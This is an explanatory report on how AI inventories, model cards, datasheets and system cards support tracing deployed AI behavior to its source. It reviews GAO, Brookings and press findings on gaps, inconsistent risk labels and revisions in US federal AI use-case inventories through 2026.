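# Model and dataset inventories as a means of tracing deployed AI behavior

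## What the records contain and what it takes to trace a behavior to its source

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence keep several kinds of written records about it. An AI inventory lists an organization's AI systems or uses, with set fields for each entry. An inventory published for outsiders to consult is also a register. A model card is a short document on a single trained model, covering its intended use, evaluation, training data and limits. A system card is a longer report that a developer publishes on a model or product as released, including safety test results. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected, what it contains and how it should be used. On model-sharing websites, it is usually called a dataset card.

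These records are relevant to tracing an AI system's behavior to its source. When a system harms someone or behaves strangely, somebody has to establish which system it was, which version of which model it ran, what data went into that model, and who is responsible. Tracing can also start with a model known to be faulty and identify every place where people use it. Some cases are malfunctions. Others are misaligned deployments, in which a system acts against what its developer or deployer intended, or people use it for something outside its purpose.

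### Who writes the records, and for whom

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2021) borrows its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. The people who make a dataset write its datasheet, answering questions about why they made it, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. The questions are meant mainly to prompt the makers to reflect and to help other people decide whether to use the data. Some would also help an investigator a good deal, such as whether the dataset has an erratum and whether a repository links to the papers or systems that use it. But Gebru and colleagues state that they did not intend datasheets for data provenance or version tracking, or as proof of what a dataset contains.

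*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that whoever releases a model should attach a card of one or two pages, because errors in commercial face recognition and other products had come to light only after release, through the people they hurt. The card is meant for software developers, buyers and policymakers, and also for affected individuals, who might use it to pursue remedies. It names the developer, the date, the version and a contact address, and has a place for uses the developer considers out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues included the version so that readers could tie known bugs to the right one.

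Mitchell and colleagues were more lenient about training data, accepting that a card may give only basic facts about it when it is proprietary. One of their two sample cards, for a classifier of toxic comments, describes its training data as "proprietary" and says only that it includes comments from online forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. A reader can learn from that card what kind of data was used, but nothing more specific. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it.

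Developers also write system cards, which describe the product as released and so are closer to what a user encounters than a description of the model alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), lists system cards with datasheets and model cards among the established ways of documenting AI. The developer's card does not cover what a customer later builds on the product.

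Inventories differ from the other three because the user of the AI writes them. The US federal inventories began with the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), in which President Trump told civilian agencies to list their non-classified and non-sensitive AI uses every year, check each for consistency with a set of principles, and fix or retire those that failed. One principle was that the use of AI, including relevant inputs and outputs, should be "well documented and traceable" as far as practicable. Two years later, Congress made the inventory a statutory duty for five years through the Advancing American AI Act, which is printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* section. Congress also encouraged a central public directory, whose stated aims were to benefit the public and would-be contractors and to identify uses that agencies have in common, but did not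 include finding failed systems.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually cited as M-25-21. Each agency must inventory its AI at least once a year, send the result to OMB and post a public version. The inventory lists use cases, the specific purposes for which the agency uses AI, and one use case may involve several models. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies reported about 3,600 use cases for 2025, according to the news outlet FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. GovExec (2026), another news outlet, reported that 445 were high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

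### Tracing backward and forward

A backward trace starts from a complaint. In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency has bought a tool that summarizes medical files for its claims examiners, and a claimant discovers that the summary of her file left out a diagnosis. The investigator has one bad output and a rough date. From these, the investigator has to find the deployment (the particular service the agency was running), then the model and version behind it on that day, then the data the developer used to train or adapt that version. The investigator also has to determine who is responsible, and the agency, the vendor and the model's developer may be three different organizations.

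Even the first step needs some surviving evidence of the output. The National Archives, in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), told agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An output's status depends on how staff use it, for instance whether the agency relies on it in a decision. Under the guidance, agencies may destroy "transitory" AI records once they no longer need them and "intermediary" ones as soon as the next record exists. The claimant's summary would probably qualify as a record because an examiner relied on it, but the agency might lawfully have destroyed a machine-made draft that the examiner rewrote.

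A forward trace starts from the model. If a developer learns that one version omits diagnoses from long files, for example, everyone running that version needs to know. Finding them requires records that are searchable by model, because the same model can be used in many products with different names. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A list of those agents by brand would show little about how many share a fault.

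A forward trace needs more complete records than a backward trace. A backward trace needs only the path for the system in question to be intact, while a forward trace must reach every deployment downstream of its starting point, and its results don't show whether any were missed.

### Five qualities of a record

Whether either kind of trace works depends on five qualities, and the lack of each one does its damage at a different point.

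- Coverage is the share of systems in use that have a record at all. Where it is low, a backward trace ends before the investigator has found any entry. In a forward trace, the unlisted deployments go on running the faulty model.
- Completeness is the share of required fields that the record-keeper has filled in. The investigator finds the entry, but the vendor's name or the description of the data is blank, and the trace stops at that field. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has told fifteen agencies to add required information to their inventories. Completeness is relative to the form, however: an agency can fill in every field and still leave out the model version if the form has no place for it.
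- Accuracy is whether the contents of a record are true of the system as it runs. Its absence can spoil any step, and it does more harm than a blank, because the investigator carries on toward the wrong model or the wrong company.
- Linkage is whether a record carries identifiers that lead to the next one, such as from a use case to a model version. A set of full and truthful records without shared identifiers leaves the investigator to match them by name and guesswork.
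- Currency is whether someone updates the record as the system changes. Without it the step from deployment to model version fails, since the investigator arrives at a version that was not running at the time.

Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for the toxicity classifier shows why a card must match the model version under investigation. It reports results for the first and fifth versions. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while the fifth's results were much more even. Anyone who checked a complaint about the first version against a card for the fifth would have concluded that the complaint was unfounded.

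An investigator therefore needs old records as well as current ones. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) page lists February 10, 2026 as the first release date of the agency's 2025 inventory, but the spreadsheet available there is dated May 4. The February version might be the relevant one for a March incident. OMB recognizes the underlying problem in M-25-21, which defines a "significant modification" as a change to an AI application, or to the context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. But OMB requires a new public inventory only once a year and mostly encourages, rather than requires, updates in between. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) did require agencies to revise their 2025 inventories later, as appropriate, to reflect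 compliance with the April 3, 2026 deadline for risk management practices on high-impact uses. Neither document requires an agency to update an entry merely because the model behind it has changed.

### An entry in the 2025 inventory

The form itself is in the 2025 reporting guidance from OMB. It has 23 general fields and nine more for high-impact uses that are fully deployed; which of them an agency must fill in depends on how far along the use is and how risky. If the benefits agency completed its entry for the summarizing tool truthfully, and labeled the use high-impact, an outside investigator could get this far:

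| Question | What the entry provides | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the system? | Agency, bureau, an email address | The responsible official, if the address is a general one |
| Since when? | The date the use became operational or the pilot began | Dates of later changes to the model |
| Who supplied it? | Whether the agency bought the system, had it built under contract or built it; the vendor's name | The contract; any other company's model inside the product |
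| Which model is it? | A broad AI classification and a description of the outputs | The model's name and version |
| What data went into it? | A free-text description of training, fine-tuning or evaluation data | A dataset identifier or a datasheet |
| What checks took place? | Answers on testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and appeals | The test results and the assessment |

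The claimant learns from the record that the agency uses AI on files like hers, which company sold it, and whether there is an appeal process. She may also find a link to a privacy impact assessment and the name of the system under which the tool holds its Authorization to Operate, the formal security approval for government software. A journalist or a congressional office could use this information to write to the right bureau.

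The trace stops at the model because the inventory entry does not identify it. A vendor may sell several products, put different models in the same product, or replace one model with another under the same product name, and the entry would look the same in each case. The agency may not know which model it is using either. Under OMB's M-25-21, agencies that have no access to a vendor's code, models or data may test a high-impact system by querying it and observing the outputs, or by sending test data to the vendor and getting results back. These are sensible ways to test a product on a given day, but they do not show the agency which version it tested.

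The data field does little to fill the gap. It is free text, so two agencies using the same dataset can describe it so differently that a search for one description would miss the other. For a purchased product, the agency can report only what the vendor chose to disclose.

The public inventory entry contains less information about who is responsible than the paperwork behind it. M-25-21 requires an agency to complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact use, and the person who accepts the risk must sign the assessment. The inventory has only a multiple-choice question on whether the agency completed it, and OMB lets agencies replace the contact address in the public file with one for general inquiries.

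OMB also lets agencies delete the use case ID from the public file. The ID is the closest thing in the inventory to a permanent identifier, because an agency may never reuse the ID of a retired use case. Without it, an outsider comparing two years' files has to match entries by name and description, both of which the agency can reword. FedScoop reports that some agencies do not maintain the IDs. An agency has to list a retired use case in only one more inventory before dropping it, so an investigator looking into an older failure has to find the older file.

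The previous year's form, set out in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), required agencies to give the Procurement Instrument Identifier, the government's number for the contract, for systems developed under contract. It also required them to report whether documentation existed for the training and evaluation data. According to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*, OMB's 2025 revision removed the contract number, added the vendor's name and dropped the question about training documentation. Neither form had a field for the model's name or version. The vendor's name is more useful to an ordinary reader, but the contract number is more useful for tracing because it identifies one agreement, while a vendor's name may cover dozens.

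An investigator can also start with a faulty model and look for where it is used. Suppose a developer announces that a certain version of its model is faulty. Searching for the developer's name in the vendor column of the federal inventory returns every listed use bought from that company, whatever the model, so most of the results may be false alarms. The search also misses any use for which the agency named a reseller or a software firm that had built the model into its own product. The investigator would still have to call the listed offices to find out which of them use the faulty version.

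### Uses outside the individual entries

Some federal AI has no inventory entry. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit an inventory, and other agencies do not have to list AI that forms part of a national security system. They also do not have to list AI for basic or applied research, unless the research aims at an application for the agency's own use, the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or there is an approved agreement to move it into operations.

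It is hard to decide which research uses belong in an inventory, and the decision can greatly change the inventory's size. NASA listed 18 use cases for 2024 and 425 for 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use had not changed much and that it had begun to include research and development uses it previously left out.

Common commercial tools form a third group. The 2020 White House order left out AI embedded in products such as word processors. In 2025, OMB's position is that listing every such tool individually is impracticable, but omitting them all would breach the statute. Agencies therefore use a single form to certify which of 20 common uses they have. These include booking travel, unlocking phones by face recognition, generating code, drafting documents, summarizing long reports and managing cybersecurity controls. A use on this list still needs its own entry if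 it is high-impact.

An investigator can learn from bulk reporting that a practice exists somewhere in an agency. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* also provides a consolidated file with estimated license counts for each category of use across the department, which gives an idea of scale but does not locate a particular deployment. Yet the tools reported in bulk may reach more staff than most of those listed individually. An OMB official told a FedScoop conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. A fault in such a chatbot would affect many people, but an investigator would have very few entries to help trace it.

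An agency may report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public on legal grounds, such as the exemptions in the freedom of information law. OMB does not let agencies withhold a use to avoid embarrassment or hide errors, and if only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest.

### How the links combine

A trace is a chain, and a short calculation shows how quickly a chain weakens. Suppose there are five links: from the complaint to the deployment, from the deployment to its inventory entry, from the entry to a model version, from the version to its training data, and from there to the responsible party. Suppose also that each link holds in 80% of cases and that a failure at one has no bearing on the others. The chance that the whole trace succeeds is then

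0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. The 80% is an invented figure, chosen because it would look respectable in an audit of any single link. For the whole chain to succeed 80% of the time, each link would have to hold in about 96% of cases.

Real links are not independent. If each of five links holds for 80% of systems, the whole chain may hold for anywhere from none to 80% of them, depending on how much the failures overlap. If all five links fail for the same fifth of systems, the other 80% can be traced from end to end. If each link fails for a different fifth, every system has one broken link and none can be traced.

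Failures will probably cluster, which would put the result above one in three. The same developer usually writes the model card, the system card and any documentation of the training data, so a single decision to say little weakens several links at once. Staufer and colleagues found that transparency varied substantially between developers. The gaps also clustered by subject. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields in their index, compared with 135 of the 240 fields on safety. The federal exclusions have a similar effect, since a system without an entry has no vendor field or data field either.

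Other kinds of dependence lower the figure. If the form omits a question, every entry lacks the answer. Someone who relies only on the structured fields of the federal inventory has almost no chance of tracing a use case to a model version, and when one of the five factors is close to zero, improving the other four hardly changes the product. Investigators also do not pick their cases at random. If careless organizations both keep poor records and run systems that fail more often, the success rate for real incidents will be lower than the average over all systems. An investigator with legal powers or a cooperative vendor can get around a missing link by asking for the contract, the service logs or the version history. Success then depends on whether those documents exist and who is willing to hand them over.

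## Audits and analyses of the US federal AI inventories

GAO and several outside analysts have measured how well some of these links hold in the federal inventories. GAO's auditors can question officials and read internal files, so they can compare an entry with the rules and sometimes with the system itself. Researchers and journalists have only the published files, but they can count every entry, look for blanks and compare successive versions.

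### GAO's review of 23 agencies

The broadest audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which covers the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 major civilian agencies. It excludes the Department of Defense, which GAO had recently reviewed separately. Twenty of the agencies listed 1,241 current and planned uses and cleared 888 of them for publication. Of the 1,241 uses, 228 were in production, 516 were planned, and 346 had no stage listed.

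Five of the 20 agencies with inventories supplied all the required information for every use: the Social Security Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Justice and Education. Together they had listed 19 uses. The other 15 agencies, whose inventories had gaps or errors, accounted for more than 98% of the entries.

Thirteen agencies omitted required items such as the life cycle stage, the responsible office or a contact person. An investigator can manage without the stage, but the office and contact were most of the information about responsibility that the early form collected. Nine agencies made up their own life cycle stages, in a total of 151 entries. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, entered "FDA approved". Nine agencies listed a total of 277 research uses, which the rules at the time excluded, and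 four had duplicate entries. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the State Department listed things that they later decided were not AI, and State removed 15 entries for that reason.

Agencies attributed problems in their inventories to staff errors, different readings of the instructions and expected changes in a project's status. VA officials said that none of the stages on the template fitted their uses and that there was no "other" option. The U.S. Agency for International Development said it had included research projects by oversight, while State had included them because it expected them to move into use. These problems are ordinary for a new form, and a better form can prevent some of them. OMB's 2025 version, for example, makes the stage a multiple-choice question.

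GAO's method was better suited to finding missing information in inventory entries than to finding systems that agencies had left out. The auditors checked each inventory against five required parts of the 2021 guidance: identifying details, contact, summary, stage and whether the entry was public. They also ran electronic tests for obvious errors and questioned officials. GAO does not describe searching for AI that was missing from the inventories.

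An agency could therefore do well by listing few systems and describing them fully. Justice passed with four uses listed. Two years later it listed 240 and classed 124 of them as affecting people's rights or safety, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). Some of that growth was probably new AI, but GAO's review gives no way to tell how many of the added uses already existed when Justice listed four. GAO also recorded, without testing them, statements by the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) that they had no AI uses.

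In an earlier inquiry, in 2021, GAO asked directly about one technology, facial recognition, and 20 agencies that employ law enforcement officers said they owned or used such systems. Most did not track their use of systems owned by others, such as a state, city or company. GAO told 13 agencies to start tracking which outside systems their employees used, and 10 had done so by November 2023.

GAO's 2023 report made 35 recommendations, 15 of them on inventories. GAO lists all 15 as open and only four of the 35 as closed, but its latest progress note dates from August 2024, so the list is a poor guide to the inventories of 2026. The notes show that GAO checks new inventories itself rather than accepting an agency's assurance. It found remaining gaps in the 2023 inventories of DHS and VA, and noted that the Department of Transportation had followed an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental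 Protection Agency said that it had updated its inventory but did not give GAO a copy.

### Systems missing from the lists

GAO did look for unlisted systems in a later audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), which covers only the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The agency's internal inventory had 126 active uses in June 2025. The auditors read IRS documents for signs of AI that had no entry and interviewed the officials responsible for it.

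GAO found that the IRS's AI inventory omitted uses in two sensitive areas, identity verification and criminal investigation. The IRS uses a contractor, ID.me, to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology, and IRS officials said they had not known the service used AI. In criminal investigation, the inventory omitted several contracted tools that gather online information to help build cases. Officials there told GAO that OMB's 2024 rules had been unclear about commercial tools and that entries might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses to the inventory.

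Omissions from the inventory matter in identity checks and criminal investigations because people have strong reasons to contest the results. GAO gives examples of omissions but does not estimate what share of IRS systems had no entry. The true number could be larger, because about 80% of the listed uses involved some contracting, yet by May 2025 procurement officials had made no effort to review existing contracts for AI. Thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. A keyword search would miss some cases, since contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. GAO pointed out that the IRS already had contract software with an AI-assisted search function, which was listed in the inventory.

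Entries were also late. The IRS started 43 of its AI uses before it published its first inventory in August 2022, but did not list them, even internally, until 2023 or later. In November 2022, it began work on a tool for detecting insider threats, which it listed in June 2025. These delays count from the start of a project, so they overstate how long working systems went unlisted.

Of the 126 entries, 62 had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter did not state the expected benefit, which hardly matters for tracing. A more serious problem for tracing is that at least a tenth did not name every business unit involved. One entry covered three uses of the same tool. The IRS had built it to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had since adopted it to select returns for ordinary audits. The IRS considered the single entry correct because the uses had a similar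 goal. GAO wanted separate entries, which would show when each unit began using the tool and whether its use was high-impact. Separate entries would also be more helpful to a taxpayer who wanted to know why the IRS had picked her return.

The IRS reviewed inventory entries for quality until early 2025, when it suspended the reviews after staff cuts. The team that maintained the inventory lost more than three quarters of its people. It then accepted partial entries because it considered a name and a contact better than nothing. This is a sensible choice for tracing if someone later completes the entries. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and issued a more detailed policy in February 2026.

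Outsiders can see much less of an agency's AI inventory than GAO did. In December 2024, the IRS's public list had 49 AI uses, while its internal inventory had 107. The rules on withholding and exclusions allow this difference.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on small business programs, found that SBA had a number of AI uses at various stages before 2025 but did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. The agency had told GAO for the 2023 review that it had no AI uses. Officials could not determine why SBA had not published inventories earlier, and cited poor documentation and staff turnover. In 2024, Senator Joni Ernst asked SBA why it had not reported AI that it had publicly acknowledged using to detect loan fraud and screen pandemic relief, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). SBA has agreed to write reporting procedures, and GAO's recommendation remains open.

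DHS's inventory listed two cybersecurity uses of AI, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that one was not AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) identifies it as the Automated Scoring and Feedback tool, which models threats. DHS reviewed entries before adding them but did not check whether they were AI. Two entries are too few to give an error rate. A superfluous entry takes up some of an investigator's time but, unlike an omission, does not hide anything.

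GAO's findings on the other cybersecurity entry, a tool that detects personal information to prevent DHS from sharing it unnecessarily, matter more for tracing. DHS had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from, so a better inventory form could not have led anyone to that data. The audit led DHS to document the source in January 2025, about a year later. GAO has closed all eight of the report's recommendations, including one that DHS verify its inventory entries.

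### How much the inventory grew

Reports differ on how much the inventory grew from 2024 to 2025 because they use different totals for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, while FedScoop and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at about 70%. All three give a 2025 total of 3,611 uses.

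OMB published its consolidated 2024 list in stages. On December 17, 2024, the day after the deadline for submissions, OMB counted 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By January 23, 2025, it had 2,133 from 41. The Departments of Justice, Transportation and Education and the National Credit Union Administration had come in late with 376 uses, which is exactly the difference. The two growth rates are then

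(3,611 − 1,757) / 1,757 ≈ 1.055, or about 105%, and

(3,611 − 2,133) / 2,133 ≈ 0.693, or about 69%.

The lower figure is the right one because it compares two complete lists. The December count also omitted about a third of the uses that affected rights or safety, listing 227 compared with 351 in January. The Justice Department accounts for all 124 of the added uses.

Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA accounted for 407 of the 1,478 added entries, as its count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because of newly reported research. Without NASA, the inventory grew 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186 uses. NASA had listed 390 uses for 2022, when GAO faulted it for including research. Changes in how the agency treated research probably explain most of the drop from 390 to 18 and the later rise to 425.

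Agencies can also change their totals by splitting or merging entries. DHS (2024) combined similar uses to avoid flooding its inventory, and merged two entries on detecting suspicious network activity. It gave the old and new ID numbers, so readers can follow the change. Federal employees told Brookings that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses, occasionally more than once, while others did not list them.

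AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register rebuilt from OMB's machine-readable file in August 2026, confirms the 2025 totals of 3,611 uses and 445 high-impact ones, though its table of high-impact uses by agency adds up to 443. It counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones, and the other 338 have no stage given. Agencies therefore report fewer than a third of the entries as fully in operation.

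| Inventory | Uses | Agencies with entries | Uses flagged as riskier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 1,241 (888 public) | 20 | – | GAO |
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | – | Brookings |
| 2024, on December 17, 2024 | 1,757 | 37 | 227 | OMB |
| 2024, on January 23, 2025 | 2,133 | 41 | 351 | OMB |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | 445 | AI Analytics |

The figures for 2022 cover only the agencies in GAO's review. For 2025, Government Executive counts 56 submitting agencies, not 41. The other 15 may have reported only common commercial tools, which agencies list in bulk. One such agency is the U.S. International Trade Commission, whose *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft products for tasks such as sorting email and drafting documents, but no individual uses.

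### Following entries from 2024 to 2025

Brookings tried to determine whether agencies had changed the risk labels on their uses. OMB's consolidated 2024 file had no use case IDs, so the analysis matched entries by agency and name. It found more than 1,000 matches, about half of the 2024 list. In principle, far more of the 2024 entries should have had a counterpart, because OMB requires agencies to keep a retired use in the inventory for one more year. But agencies may drop entries that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion, and the matching misses uses that were renamed.

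Of the 207 matched uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Brookings concludes that 85% kept their status, which suggests some consistency between the Biden and Trump administrations. But the 2024 inventory had 351 flagged uses, and the other 144, about 41%, had no match. Some may have been discontinued and others renamed. If an agency renamed a use and lowered its risk label at the same time, the analysis could not detect the change.

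Agencies are partly responsible for the missing IDs. According to Brookings, the Departments of Education, Health and Human Services (HHS) and State and the General Services Administration were among those that published no unique IDs in 2025. At the Treasury, the ID format varies from office to office. Because the ID is optional in public files, these omissions don't necessarily break any rule.

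The link from a use to its supplier is also weak. Brookings found that a majority of the 2025 entries gave no details about how the system was developed. Among the more than 1,600 that did, contractors had worked on about 63%, and on 72% of the uses already deployed. Some blanks are reasonable, since an agency planning a project may not have chosen a supplier yet. Searching by product works to some extent where agencies filled in the names. Government Executive found 102 uses with a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude, which the administration has since ordered agencies to stop using. These counts are minimums because a search misses products that agencies did not name.

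### Unanswered questions about safeguards

For fully deployed high-impact uses, the answers to the form's nine safeguard questions can help an investigator even though the underlying documents are not in the inventory. If an agency reports that it completed an impact assessment, the investigator can request the signed document.

AI Analytics tallied the answers on eight safeguards and found that 317 or 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, about 71%, had no answer for each one. Brookings reports that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. The figures differ because they measure different things. AI Analytics counts each safeguard separately across all 445 uses, including any that need no answers because they are still in planning, in a pilot or retired. Brookings includes only deployed uses, but counts an entry as deficient if a single answer is missing or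 given as "in process".

The AI Analytics data list a completed impact assessment for only 37 of the 445 uses, so at least 408 (92%) lack something by Brookings' stricter standard. Excluding the uses that need no answers would plausibly lower this share to somewhere above 85%, which would make the two analyses consistent.

The 71% is not a rate of noncompliance, and the AI Analytics tables do not show how many of the blanks belong to deployed uses. The Brookings figure is closer to such a rate, but it does not distinguish agencies halfway through an assessment from those that have not begun. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the safeguards in place, so "in process" could be a truthful and permissible answer when they first published their inventories in January. A blank was harder to justify for a deployed use, since the form called for an answer. However, a blank does not mean "no",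 and AI Analytics records it as "not stated".

The question about appeals had the fewest positive answers. Agencies reported an established appeals process for 16 of the 445 uses, reported one in progress for 78, and considered the question inapplicable to 34.

VA strongly affects all of these rates because it runs 215 of the high-impact uses. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that VA's 2024 entries had described how it managed risks and protected veterans. The 2025 entries have less detail. She acknowledged that VA might be taking the same care without describing it publicly, but said the omission gave her less confidence.

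### The dispute over "principal basis"

The safeguard questions apply only if the agency labels a use high-impact. The 2024 rules required agencies to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, whereas the 2025 rules require the AI's output to be a principal basis for the decision. Brookings found 32 downgraded uses, and for more than half of them the agency said the AI did not meet the 2025 test. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses included machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. Agencies upgraded eight uses, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

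Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventories, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler objected that AI often informs a person who then decides, so it can be very hard to tell whether the output was the principal basis for the decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. Her test would lead to fewer disputes, but it would also cover tools that contribute very little. If the label applied to most of the inventory, reviewers could no longer use it to decide where to look first.

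Agencies apply the current test differently, which is a more serious problem. Within DHS, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) lowered the label on any use whose output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) kept the high-impact label on uses whose output it said was not the sole basis. These positions are compatible, since an output can be the main basis for a decision without being the only one. But two offices at Justice gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Brookings notes that PATTERN has previously been linked to decisions on early release. An investigator who found only the "not high-impact" entry would not expect any safeguards.

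Agencies also differ widely in the share of uses they label high-impact. HHS labels two of its 447 uses high-impact, while VA labels 215 of its 367. A larger share of VA's uses support health and medical services (45%, against 20% at HHS), but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

The government-wide share of flagged uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, while their number rose from 351 to 445. Part of the fall comes from NASA, which has one high-impact use among its 425. Without NASA in either year, the share falls from 16.6% to 13.9%. Agencies labeled another 110 uses "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", meaning that OMB's rules presume them to be high-impact but the agency decided they were not. AI Analytics warns that a text search for "high-impact" also matches these, which would give a count of 555.

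### DHS's revision of July 2026

DHS published a revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline for applying the safeguards. It listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and included most of the previously missing answers about safeguards. In *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), FedScoop compared the revision with the January version and asked outside experts about the changes. DHS did not respond to FedScoop before publication, so the reasons for many of the changes are unknown.

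In some entries, information disappeared. CBP reclassified its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" use from high-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not to be high-impact. It gave no justification and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called this possibly the most troubling entry in the set because CBP had done the work and then removed the evidence.

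ICE changed the status of a license plate reading tool from deployment back to pilot, again without explanation, and deleted the safeguard answers, all of which had read "in-progress". Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards. DHS had said that the tool became operational in September 2025. The July file lists it as a pilot, so someone investigating a stop from that autumn would need the January file to learn that ICE had regarded it as operational.

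DHS did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications, with facial recognition to detect fraud. DHS wrote that the database serves as an advanced search function and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. Readers may disagree, but they can examine the stated reason. DHS also raised one use to high-impact, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screening tool "Answer Engine", and supplied safeguard information for it. DHS considered an appeal process inapplicable, but Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from traveling.

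The same revision contained an entry that Bowman praised as good disclosure. It covers a real-time translation tool, developed with Microsoft Azure, that ICE uses in immigration interviews. The new entry names the vendor, describes the risks and what ICE does about them, and gives a start date of June 2025. In January 2026, when the tool had been running for about seven months, the inventory had listed it as pre-deployment, with no date. The public inventory did not show it as deployed until a year after it started. If a mistranslation had harmed someone during that year, a search of the inventory would have found an entry indicating that the tool was not yet in use.

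DHS retired four uses, including ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. It retired a Coast Guard tool for detecting people in distress in the water, which the January version had called a pilot although it had been operational since September 2024. These uses remain in the file, marked as retired. But DHS deleted the entry for AskTSA without giving a reason. AskTSA, an assistant that sorted customers' questions for human agents, had been in use since December 2024. DHS may have decided that the tool no longer belonged in the inventory, in which case OMB's rules would allow the deletion, or it may have stopped using the tool, in which case DHS should have listed AskTSA as retired.

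OMB's consolidated file apparently does not include these changes. When AI Analytics rebuilt its register on August 20, it still counted 110 uses as presumed high-impact but not high-impact, the same number FedScoop had reported in April, even though DHS had moved several uses into that category in July. An investigator who relies on the government-wide file therefore also needs to check the agency's own version and save a copy, since the next revision may remove information.

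### What the inventories have made possible

The criticisms of the inventories depend heavily on information that agencies did not publish before 2022. Reporters could see what DHS deleted because it had published the earlier version, and the entries filed by both offices allowed Brookings to find the conflicting labels on PATTERN.

The number of agencies with entries rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings, and nine of the 41 had entries for the first time. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, which had told GAO that it used no AI, listed six uses for 2024. The data have also become easier to compare. OMB had already released a consolidated list for 2023, and with the 2024 inventory it began to publish the combined data on GitHub. FedScoop credits that step with making the agencies' files more uniform. The combined file allows independent groups to recount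 the totals and get the same answer.

Auditors use the inventories as a starting point. For a review of generative AI, GAO selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported such uses, then examined the inventories of the 11 that had to submit one. The inventories helped GAO identify where to ask about benefits and difficulties, though it could not answer those questions from the inventories themselves.

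An inventory can also help the agency that keeps it. GAO found that two IRS business units had built similar tools to analyze the same tax form for possible audit issues. Officials in one unit said they might have avoided the time and cost of developing their newer tool if they had known about the other one sooner. Searching an inventory for similar tools would also help the agency with a forward trace.

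The bulk list of commercial tools is sometimes more specific than the individual entries. The International Trade Commission's list gives the product used for each task, such as M365 Copilot or Teams, and an estimated range for the number of users. The form for individual uses has a field for the vendor but no separate field for the product.

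## Public registers compared with independent counts of systems in use

GAO could find unlisted AI at the IRS because it had access to internal documents and officials. Readers of a public register lack that access, so they can spot a blank field in an entry but can't tell when a whole system has been left out. A register with 100 entries looks the same whether the government runs 110 systems or 1,000. To estimate coverage, readers need a second list that was compiled without using the register.

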